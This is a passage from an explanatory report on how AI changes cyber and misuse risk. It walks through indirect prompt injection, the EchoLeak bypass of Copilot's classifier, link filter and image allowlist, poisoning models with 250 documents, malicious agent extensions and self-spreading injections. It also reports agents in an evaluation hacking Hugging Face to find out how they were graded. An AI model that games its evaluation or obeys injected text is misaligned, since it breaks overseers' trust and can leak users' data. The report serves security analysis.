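The two researchers concluded that this use of AI raised only moderate concern. The questions in their assessment are much better than those in the benchmark, but the answers are less exact. The seven judgements are opinions, without numbers or weights, and another pair of specialists could reasonably reach a different conclusion.

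They also said they would change their minds if, for example, an open-weight model without safety training scored much higher on their test, because it might help novices more than expected. Another example was a freely available tool that automates the later stages of a ransomware attack, after the break-in. Costs could also change their conclusion. They cited a 2024 analysis by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found that AI cost about one-thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks both could do.

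They took seriously the objection that researchers should track all abilities as an early warning, because nobody can predict which ones will become dangerous. They agreed that their own list probably missed crucial factors, but replied that researchers have limited time and must set priorities.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor made a more general version of the argument in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. A new method first has to become a usable product. People then have to adopt it, and organisations have to change how they work. Electric power stations had been running for nearly 40 years before factories became much more productive, partly because owners had to redesign their buildings around electric power.

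Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a gap between capability and reliability. A system may do a task well in a demonstration but fail too often for anyone to depend on it. Exams can hide this gap. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests recall of legal knowledge, so the score is weak evidence that the model could do a lawyer's job.

On misuse, people who think the added risk is small stress the defences an attack still faces after a model has produced its answer. An AI-written phishing email still has to get past a spam filter, a browser's warnings, the operating system's security and a trained employee. These defences developed against human attackers and mostly work the same way whoever wrote the message. The harm from a more capable model therefore depends on how well they work.

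Slow adoption by companies is weak evidence that criminals will adopt AI slowly. The two authors acknowledge this in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, writing that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They instead base their case about misuse on the balance between attack and defence, and on society's ability to withstand harm. Unreliability also matters less to some attackers than to most businesses. A hacker whose tool fails nine times in ten may run it again, though a terrorist group that fails once may attract the police.

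Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised their position further that September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also wrote that they had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They now describe offensive hacking as an urgent risk because agents can carry it out autonomously, and think it plausible that better agents will upset the balance between attack and defence.

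They kept the rest of the framework. They think the incidents support their expectation of gradual change, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects more of the framework, disputing six of its theses, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

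### The bottleneck calculation

Sceptics often argue that AI helps with the wrong steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has five steps. The attacker has a 0.3 chance of success at each of four steps and a 0.01 chance at the fifth, which is the bottleneck. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00008

If AI doubles the chance at each of the four easier steps and does nothing for the bottleneck, the result is:

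0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0013

The attack is now 16 times as likely to succeed, but the chance is still only about one in 770. Even if AI made the four easier steps certain to succeed, the chance could not exceed one in 100. A hard step that AI does not make easier therefore limits the absolute chance of success per attempt, however capable AI becomes at the other steps.

The relative increase depends on how much room for improvement the other steps have, and the bottleneck does not cap it. Here, making the four steps certain would multiply the original chance by more than 120. If the attacker already had a 0.9 chance at each of them, making them certain would multiply it by only about 1.5. The claim that help is useless unless it reaches the bottleneck is therefore right only when the other steps are already easy.

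*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for judging risk by absolute rather than relative increases, because the same percentage rise means far more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks. In absolute terms, the sixteenfold rise adds about 0.12 percentage points per attempt. That increase could be negligible for a small theft but very serious for an attack that would kill thousands.

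The risk also depends on the number of attempts. With one attempt a year, the yearly chance of a success rises from about 0.008% to 0.13% and cannot exceed 1%. With 100 independent attempts a year, it rises from about 0.8% to 12%, and the upper limit is about 63%. A low cap per attempt is therefore more reassuring for rare attacks than for cybercrime, where attempts are common. The cap also assumes that each attack gets only one try at the hardest step. If failing has few consequences and AI makes retrying quick, a hacker's overall chance of getting past that step rises with every try.

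Sceptics suggest that the main obstacles to using biological weapons are largely physical. The 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists getting materials, using specialised equipment and applying tacit knowledge. A model's advice adds less the more an attack depends on these.

### Agents and accumulating risk

One reply to the sceptics is that agents now carry out whole sequences of steps. Analysts have tended to assess each step of an attack separately. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), for instance, divides attacks on computer systems into seven steps and assesses AI's marginal risk at each. This helps find bottlenecks, but it can miss the work of connecting the steps, which may itself be a barrier. A chatbot user who gets a correct answer still has to know what to ask next, while an agent can read the result of one step and start another. If an agent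 also doubled the chance of success at the bottleneck in the example above, the attack would be 32 times as likely to succeed as it was at first, and the cap on its chance of success would rise from 0.01 to 0.02.

The automated intrusion reported in November 2025 and the attack on Hugging Face both support this reply for hacking, but neither shows how many criminals can carry out such attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan note that security practitioners largely blamed the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's failure to take basic precautions. The reply is weaker for attacks that depend on a controlled material.

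Another reply is that small marginal risks add up. Suppose the yearly chance of some severe incident is 1%, and companies will release any model that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk from models already available. If each model adds that much, the chance is 3% after 20 releases, even though every model met this limit. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) trace the problem to the baseline. A "post-AI" baseline includes the riskiest models already out, so it rises with each release. A "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, stays fixed and would show that the risk had tripled. Alaga and Chen found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used.

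*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a company can make any increase in risk look acceptable by splitting it into smaller steps. The post also gives the hypothetical example of ten companies that each add 1% risk in a month, for a total of 10%, though a footnote calls such sums naive because the companies' risks overlap and are correlated.

The moving baseline is a practical problem because some companies compare themselves with rivals. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred to risk relative to competitors' models. The six included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A company might weaken its safeguards if a competitor had released a similar model with weaker ones. Anthropic and OpenAI argued that this would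 add little to the total risk.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can know this, since it would have to judge how capable a rival's model is and how strong its safeguards are, without fully seeing those safeguards. They also warn that one careless developer could lead many others to relax their safeguards at once. They observe that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. California's SB 53 partly avoids the problem, because its baseline excludes information from other general-purpose models.

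Small increases in risk can add up, so AI as a whole could add a lot of risk even if each new model adds little. But the total isn't necessarily large, since 20 increases of almost nothing still add up to almost nothing. A sceptic can agree to measure risk against a pre-AI baseline and still argue that the total is small, because attackers use AI in place of tools they already had and still face obstacles that AI doesn't remove.

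### Which sceptical claims have aged

The claims that depended on what models could do are the most out of date. Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested models that are now several generations old, and they expected accuracy to rise. They also wrote that agents often required custom software and "immense skill to build", which is no longer true in 2026. Kapoor and colleagues found that the marginal risk from automated flaw-finding was low, assuming that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Two of them now think such a change is plausible. Citing these results as evidence about current models therefore means relying on assumptions that have failed or are in doubt.

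The arguments about how to assess added risk apply however capable a model is. A capable model adds no risk where an attacker would have succeeded just as often without it, and perfect instructions don't supply a controlled chemical. Benchmark scores don't measure who would use an ability or how often. Applying these arguments to newer models now leads to different answers, but few people have done so carefully. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) still recommends comparing each open-weight model with existing tools and closed models, and finds that most evaluations don't do this systematically.

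## The case that AI systems are themselves the main new exposure

Many security researchers worry more about the AI that victims use than the AI that attackers use. When a company connects an AI assistant to its email, files, code and payments, a thief can try to take control of the assistant, and may not need AI to do it.

Security researchers told Fortune (2025) that it was unclear whether the benefits of agents were worth the risk, because agents need deep access, including passwords and permission to act for their users. Mario Fritz, a computer scientist at the CISPA research centre in Germany, writes in *Fundamental Risks in the Current Deployment of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) that the potential harm grows with what the AI can do. He compares these models to an operating system because they increasingly control the decisions and logic of the applications around them.

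The substitution argument is weaker here, because instructions hidden in an email have no effect unless an AI assistant reads the inbox. The argument still partly applies, since a fraudster might have got the same data by tricking the inbox's owner.

### How indirect prompt injection works

Secure software keeps instructions apart from data. A mail program, for example, displays the words in a message and doesn't run them as commands. Attackers exploit failures of this separation, as in SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which someone types a database command into a form that expects a surname. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after this attack.

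Language models have no such separation. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any text the system fetches all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Developers can label the parts and train the model to prioritize some of them, which makes the model less likely to follow the wrong text but doesn't rule it out.

An indirect attack has five steps:

1. The attacker puts instructions where an AI system will probably read them, such as an email, a web page or a comment in some code.
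2. The system's owner makes an ordinary request, perhaps for a summary of the day's messages.
3. The system fetches the attacker's text and adds it to the same sequence as the request.
4. The model follows the attacker's instructions as if they had come from the owner.
5. The agent carries them out with the owner's permissions.

Ordinary access controls don't prevent the last step, because the owner gave the agent permission to open those files and send those messages.

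Until 2023, researchers mostly assumed that hostile instructions came from the model's own user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the user is the victim. They demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools, and test applications they had built on GPT-4. If a Bing user had allowed the chat sidebar to read the current web page, text on that page could steer the model even if it was invisible to the user.

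The attacker can put the instructions on a page and wait for a search to turn it up, email them directly, or persuade users to paste them in. A short injection can also tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. Greshake and colleagues expected the results to include stolen data, fraud, false summaries, disabled services and messages that spread from one assistant to the next. They also noted that prompt injection takes less technical skill and money than other attacks on machine learning. The barrier to misuse is therefore low for the simplest attacks, which only require the attacker to write a persuasive paragraph.

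Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduced the problem of data theft to three conditions. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all of these:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

Email alone can provide all three. The last condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because a request to load an image from a website can carry stolen text in the image's address. Removing any one condition prevents this kind of theft, but may also make the agent not worth having. An agent that reads untrusted content and has permission to delete files or pay invoices can do other damage without meeting all three conditions.

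Willison listed 17 products and features where researchers had found this kind of hole between April 2023 and June 2025, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. These fixes work, but the model still can't reliably distinguish whose instructions it is following, so researchers keep finding new routes. In July 2026, four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traced all four attacks to the same flaw.

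### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a user's email, documents and chats. In early 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot leak this material by sending the user one email. The user didn't have to click on anything. Aim Labs called the flaw EchoLeak.

The researchers had to get past four defences:

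- Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected instructions. The researchers worded theirs as if for a human reader and never mentioned AI, and the classifier missed them.
- Copilot retrieves only text that seems relevant to the user's question. The researchers made their email cover many topics, so that an ordinary question about work could bring it up.
- Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links in a less common format.
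- The page could load images only from approved addresses. The researchers found a Microsoft service on the approved list that would pass a request on to their own server.

After Copilot retrieved the email, the model put sensitive information from the user's material into the address of an image. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it sent that information to the researchers.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and disclosed it in June 2025, saying that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak shows that outsiders could have attacked a widely used product in this way, but no theft is known. The attack also took far more skill than writing a persuasive paragraph, because the researchers needed a gap in all four defences at once. Defences like these can restore part of the barrier to attack even when the model remains easy to fool.

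### How often injections succeed

In the largest public test, held in spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute offered prizes to people who could make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. The successes included leaks of private data and unauthorised financial actions. Attacks hidden in content the agent would read worked almost five times as often as attacks typed into the chat.

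Attackers can try repeatedly, so an average success rate of 3% understates the risk. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models weren't consistently harder to fool, so there was little reason to expect that better capabilities alone would solve the problem.

A later competition tested only indirect injection and also required attackers to hide what they had done from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This seventeenfold difference shows that developers' choices affect how vulnerable a model is.

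Figures that Anthropic published with Opus 4.5 in November 2025 show that attackers succeed more often when they can make more attempts. On a Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks, the success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success each time, an attacker with 100 attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time. Some scenarios are evidently much harder to attack than others, so extrapolating from the single-attempt rate in this way overstates what a persistent attacker can do.

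*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 results for a newer model, GPT-6 Sol. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions but only 97.13% of indirect injections. One in 10,000 direct attempts succeeded, compared with about one in 35 indirect ones. Individual attacks can succeed much more often than the average. OpenAI describes an injection, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked 50% of the time when a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

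These percentages come from different tests, so they don't show a trend. They also don't measure the chance that a hostile email will take over somebody's assistant. Competitors can see why an attempt failed and adjust the next one, while a real attacker may get no feedback. A company can also add protections around the model that a test leaves out. But a real attacker can send the same message to a million inboxes. Willison considers even a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security, because attackers will look for the other 5%.

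OpenAI has acknowledged that firm guarantees against prompt injection are "challenging", as The Decoder reports, and expects the problem to require years of work.

### Extensions and connectors

A model becomes an agent partly through its connections to other software. Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 so that any compatible assistant can use any compatible tool. Agents can also load "skills", packages of instructions and code for a particular job.

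One group that can attack through these connections is outsiders who can write to a service the agent reads. Willison describes a flaw involving GitHub's official MCP server, which let an agent read public bug reports, open private code and publish changes. Anyone could file a bug report containing instructions, so this single connector met all three of his conditions. Connectors that are safe alone can also be dangerous together. If a user combines a tool that reads private files with another that fetches web pages, no single company is responsible for the combination.

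The other group is the people who write extensions. In September 2025 Koi Security, a company that checks software add-ons, reported that an unofficial connector for the email service Postmark had started secretly sending its author a copy of every message that agents sent through it. Earlier versions had worked normally, so checking the connector before installing it wouldn't have helped.

Koi also examined 2,857 skills in the public marketplace for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and reported in early 2026 that 341 of them, or about 12%, were malicious. This figure counts skills listed rather than installed, so the share of users affected could be much lower, or higher if the malicious skills were popular. App stores and browser add-ons have had the same problem for years, but agent extensions can now attack through plain-language instructions as well as code, and ordinary malware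 scanners weren't built to look for those instructions.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also try to influence a model before anyone uses it. Developers train models on vast amounts of text from the internet, so anybody who can publish a web page has some chance of adding to the training data. In a poisoning attack, the attacker contributes text designed to give the model a hidden behaviour, often one that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger phrase.

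Tampering with training data can be cheap. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines large image collections that consist of lists of web addresses, some of which had expired. By buying expired addresses and changing what they displayed, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of two popular collections for about $60.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Many researchers had assumed so, which would make larger models harder to poison. The team trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250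 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

The attack didn't work reliably with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked on every size of model tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training data. A lone attacker can easily write 250 documents, whereas an attack that required a fixed share of the training data would become impractical for one person as datasets grew.

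The hidden behaviour in the study was producing gibberish, which is a nuisance rather than a disaster. The researchers chose it because it is easy to measure, and said they didn't know whether the pattern would hold for much larger models or more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The largest model in the study is also small by current standards. In practice, the poisoned documents would have to get past the developer's filtering, and the hidden behaviour would have to survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. The attacker would then have to get the trigger phrase in front of the finished model, though an email or web page could do that. The study therefore removes one reason to think poisoning is impractical, but doesn't show that anyone can use it to cause serious harm.

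### Flaws in AI-written code

When a company deploys insecure code written by a model, the entry point is in the finished program. Anyone who can reach the program can try to exploit the flaw, even if neither the attacker nor the program uses AI.

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) gave GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, 89 programming tasks with a real risk of security mistakes. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. The security company Veracode ran a similar test with more than 100 models for its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) and found flaws in 45% of cases. Newer and larger models wrote code that worked more often but wasn't noticeably more secure.

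Both tests used tasks where mistakes were likely, so they don't imply that 40% of all AI-written programs are unsafe. They also lacked a human baseline, and people often write insecure code too. *Lost at C* (Sandoval et al., 2023) provided a baseline by having 58 students write a program in C, some with an AI assistant and some without. The students with the assistant introduced serious security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. The difference is small, but the study used students and a model that is now very old.

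Even if AI makes no more mistakes per line of code than people do, it writes many more lines, and a company that can't review them all will release more flaws. AI can also find and repair flaws in ordinary software, so the total number of exploitable flaws could rise or fall.

Invented software packages are easier to attribute to AI. Programs usually rely on packages that other people have published, and models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) tested 16 models by generating 576,000 code samples and found that almost 20% of the recommended packages were fictional. Many of the invented names came up repeatedly, so an attacker can publish malware under one of them and wait for someone to install it. About 5% of the packages recommended by commercial models were invented, compared with 22% for open-source models, which suggests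 that model developers can reduce this problem.

### Muse and Dots

Until autumn 2026, most people who gave an AI agent access to their accounts were programmers or office workers. On 8 September, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can work through a user's email and other accounts and make purchases. It had 2.5 million downloads in its first 13 days, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower cited in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026). By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026).

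OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes the company's version, Dots, as always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across the apps a user connects. At first, individuals could get them only on a plan costing at least $100 a month. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers worldwide who pay $20 a month. A dot can read a connected inbox and sign in to websites with saved passwords.

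Both products easily meet Willison's three conditions, and their makers know it. Meta designed Muse on the assumption that the agent may be under attack, as Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*. Each user's agent runs in an isolated compartment of its own cloud computer and never sees the user's real passwords. A separate program called Sentinel checks everything the agent sends out. Meta also offers up to $130,000 for reporting a successful prompt injection that affects a single user.

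In November the security firm NebuSec demonstrated an attack on that design, described in *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (The Hacker News, 2026). When Muse opened a malicious web page, the page could make the agent send the user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server without asking for approval. By combining this with a flaw in Muse's browser and another in the Linux operating system, the researchers took full control of the user's cloud computer, including the stored passwords and Sentinel.

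NebuSec carried out the attack in a laboratory and did not get from one user's computer into another's. It says Muse's developers fixed the weaknesses before publication, though Meta hasn't confirmed this publicly. The full attack took expert work, as EchoLeak did, but the first stage, which exposed private conversations, needed neither of the two extra flaws.

Researchers found at least three other flaws in Muse:

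- One would have allowed a Muse user to reach sensitive internal Meta databases, and Meta fixed it just before the launch, according to Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*.
- Another affected the Mac app. Malware already on the computer could take over the agent, and Columbus reports that Meta released a fix within a day.
- A third could have given an attacker access to a user's cloud computer. Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) says that Meta responded by adding a clearer warning to the product.

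Several of these are ordinary software flaws rather than failures of the model. They still support the view that the agent is a new exposure, because attackers have good reason to look for flaws in a program that holds someone's messages, passwords and payment details.

There is less public evidence about attacks on Dots. Users approve every purchase, which limits direct theft. Approval for signing in is looser, because a dot stays signed in to a website until the session expires (Xcelcor, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*, 2026). OpenAI told users that its protections against hidden instructions reduce the risk but don't remove it. The company plans to give Dots their own email addresses, which will help people arrange meetings but also let strangers send text directly to an agent.

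### From exposure to harm

A list of entry points, like the attack surface metric, doesn't measure how likely harm is. There is much less evidence on how many attackers try each entry point and what they gain than on which entry points exist. Most of the cases above are demonstrations by researchers, whose job is to find flaws. Criminals may have been slower to use prompt injection because phishing and stolen passwords still work well. They may also have used it without anyone noticing, since an agent that leaks data looks much like one working normally.

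Most of the known harm, and most of what researchers have demonstrated, is data theft, which can be very serious for the person or company involved but falls far short of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. One attack in 2026 went further. Hackers got Meta's AI support assistant to hand over hundreds of high-profile Instagram accounts and sold some of them, according to OffSeq's *Meta AI Hands Over High-Profile Instagram Accounts to Hackers*. They disguised their location and altered photographs to pass a selfie check. The hackers dealt with the assistant themselves, so this wasn't indirect injection, but the basic problem was similar in that the assistant had the power to reset accounts and could be persuaded to use it.

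Meta said there had been no breach of its systems. Heal Security reports that researchers objected to this description because the owners had lost their accounts whether or not anyone had broken into a database. If companies don't count a manipulated assistant as a breach, breach statistics will understate this kind of harm.

The claim that exposed AI systems matter more than AI's help to attackers is therefore plausible for computer crime, but it has little bearing on biological or chemical weapons, since taking over someone's inbox doesn't give an attacker a pathogen. The most relevant route to a severe incident is one where many systems fail together or an agent controls something dangerous, such as industrial equipment.

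### When many services share one model

Companies used to write much of their own software, so a flaw in one company's system often left others unaffected, though there were exceptions, such as flaws in Windows. Now thousands of services send their requests to a handful of models. Tenable, a security company that found several ways to steal data through ChatGPT, pointed out that hundreds of millions of people use such models every day and could be vulnerable. Switching to a different model may not help much, because in both competitions attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

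Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million people use the same agent and that each account has a one in a million chance of being taken over in a given year. The expected number of takeovers is ten a year, whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, there will probably be about ten, and the chance of even a thousand in a year is practically zero. If accounts can only be taken over all at once, through a single shared flaw, there is a one in a million chance each year that all ten million are taken over. At just over $100 per account, the total loss would exceed the $1 billion threshold in California's law. Sharing a model can therefore make a severe incident more likely without changing the expected number of compromised accounts.

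The all-or-nothing version is too pessimistic for most injections, because even when agents share a flawed model, someone still has to get the attacker's text to each one. The isolation between users contained even NebuSec's full takeover. Koebler's case is more worrying in this respect, because that flaw led from a single user's computer into Meta's own systems.

A self-copying message would solve the attacker's delivery problem. Greshake and colleagues predicted in 2023 that an injection could spread like a computer worm, with each assistant that reads it sending it on to others. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its automated testing system had found such injections among simulated agents, which copied them into their own emails and files. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulation. To keep spreading,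 a real worm would also have to cause at least one new infection per infected agent on average. If each infected agent sends the message to 20 others and 3% of them follow it, each infection leads to 0.6 new ones on average and the outbreak dies out. At 6% it leads to 1.2, and the outbreak can grow. Fairly small improvements in resistance, or limits on how many messages an agent can send, could therefore keep an outbreak to a few infections instead of millions.

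Shared systems are also quicker to repair. Microsoft closed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything, whereas flaws in ordinary software can stay open for years because people don't update. This advantage depends on someone noticing the attack in time and on one company being able to fix it. It disappears when users have assembled an agent from other people's extensions, or when thousands of people have already downloaded a poisoned model.

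## The case that defenders gain as much as attackers

A model that finds a flaw in a mail server can help a criminal break in, and it can help an engineer fix the flaw. People who stress defence accept that AI lowers barriers and adds entry points, but they think the likelihood of harm depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how a technology changes the relative difficulty of attacking and defending. In the four-factor equation, better defences reduce the chance that each attempt succeeds. If AI doubles the number of attempts and also lets defenders halve that chance, the expected number of successful attacks stays the same.

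### A finite stock of flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. They expected this to benefit attackers at first and defenders later. For example, a wall along half a border does little good because an invader can go round it, so a wall along the whole border protects far more than twice as well.

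For software, they imagined a program with a fixed number of flaws, N. Over some period the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and any flaw the defender finds becomes useless to the attacker. The attacker is left with the flaws that the defender missed, which security specialists call zero-days. As long as neither side has found everything:

expected zero-days = A × (N − D) ÷ N

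The fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender missed. The middle column below shows the formula's results for ten flaws and equally matched sides. The last column follows from the same assumptions if each side finds exactly the number shown.

| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero-days | Chance of at least one zero-day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | over 99% |
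| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

When both sides find only a few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so extra effort by both helps the attacker. Once each finds more than half, the defender has found so many that further effort by both hurts the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the end of this process "defensive saturation".

The last column is less encouraging for defenders. When attacker and defender each find eight flaws instead of five, the expected number of zero-days falls by more than a third, but the attacker still almost certainly has one. An attacker who needs only one way in loses little until the defender has found nearly every flaw, unless other defences stop the attack later.

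The turning point comes when each side finds half of all flaws, so it comes much later in a program with more flaws. If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side goes from finding ten to finding 100, the expected number of zero-days rises from 9.9 to 90. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better search tools as an increase in both sides' effort, so the same improvement in AI could help defenders of a small, well-examined program and attackers of a large, neglected one.

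Developers also keep adding flaws, which the simple model doesn't include. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought defence would have a decisive advantage in the long run if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than developers introduced new ones. AI speeds up both the search for flaws and the writing of new code that may contain them.

Some conflicts never reach saturation. If each interceptor stops its missile nine times in ten, an average of one missile gets through when ten are fired at ten interceptors, and ten get through when 100 are fired at 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that a ship could ever launch enough interceptors to close every path, partly because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Phishing, which they left for later work, may resemble missile defence more than flaw-finding. A filter that misses a fixed share of messages lets more through as the volume grows,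 and attackers do not run out of messages to send.

### When both sides use the same tools

The formula assumes that the flaws one side finds are independent of those the other finds. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, argued in 2005 that attackers were unlikely to have found the flaws that defenders found, so finding and fixing them did little good. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model supports this conclusion when effort is low, but not when it is high.

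AI may make the two sides' discoveries overlap more, because they can use similar models, and under the formula this helps the defender. If both sides find the same five flaws out of ten, the attacker has no zero-days instead of an expected 2.5. There is some sign of overlap in practice. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg listed duplicates as a problem and noted that more than one person runs the same tools.

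Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, now draws the opposite conclusion from the overlap, expecting attackers with similar tools to find the same flaws and exploit them before defenders can deploy patches. Garfinkel and Dafoe model a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, while Rescorla counts the days or months before the repair reaches people's computers. Whether overlap helps or hurts defenders therefore depends on how quickly they make repairs.

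Researchers at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubt that there is one answer to whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments from the literature for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, and asked how advances in AI would change each. Lohn listed 44 expected effects and concluded that AI will strengthen some aspects of offence and defence, weaken others and leave some unchanged. In a report for the think tank CNAS (2025), Caleb Withers found that AI had historically helped defenders but that more autonomous systems could shift the balance towards attackers.

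Lohn was more worried by the end of that year. In an op-ed summarised on CSET's website, *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), he warned that layered defences could break down against adaptive attackers working at scale. If four independent layers each let through one attempt in ten, on average one in 10,000 will get past all four, and an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

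### Defending against the results of misuse

Rescorla's main advice is that society should concentrate on the "downstream impacts" of misuse, meaning what attackers do with a model's help, because he is pessimistic about preventing misuse. He considers the refusals and filters on companies' models only modestly effective. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing. Determined attackers will therefore have capable AI, though perhaps slightly behind the best models.

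For hacking, that means fewer flaws to exploit. Rescorla prioritizes critical systems (such as hospitals, power and water) and widely used open-source software that no large company supports. Both often lack money for security, and he thinks government funding and coordination could help a great deal.

Rescorla also discusses using AI to rewrite old programs in languages that rule out common kinds of memory error. Such rewrites used to cost too much, but in 2026 engineers used an Anthropic model to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, in Rust in less than two weeks. He is unsure whether rewrites make software safer overall, since nobody can easily review that much new code.

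The argument is about sophisticated and well-funded attackers. A safeguard they can evade may still stop a novice who doesn't know how to run an open-weight model, so prevention can still be useful alongside stronger defences. But Rescorla's advice has an advantage over safeguards, because repairing a flaw stops every attacker from exploiting it, whichever model they use.

### Finding flaws in 2026

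In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and gave selected companies and open-source projects access through Project Glasswing. The months since have been a large, uncontrolled test of whether defenders can keep up.

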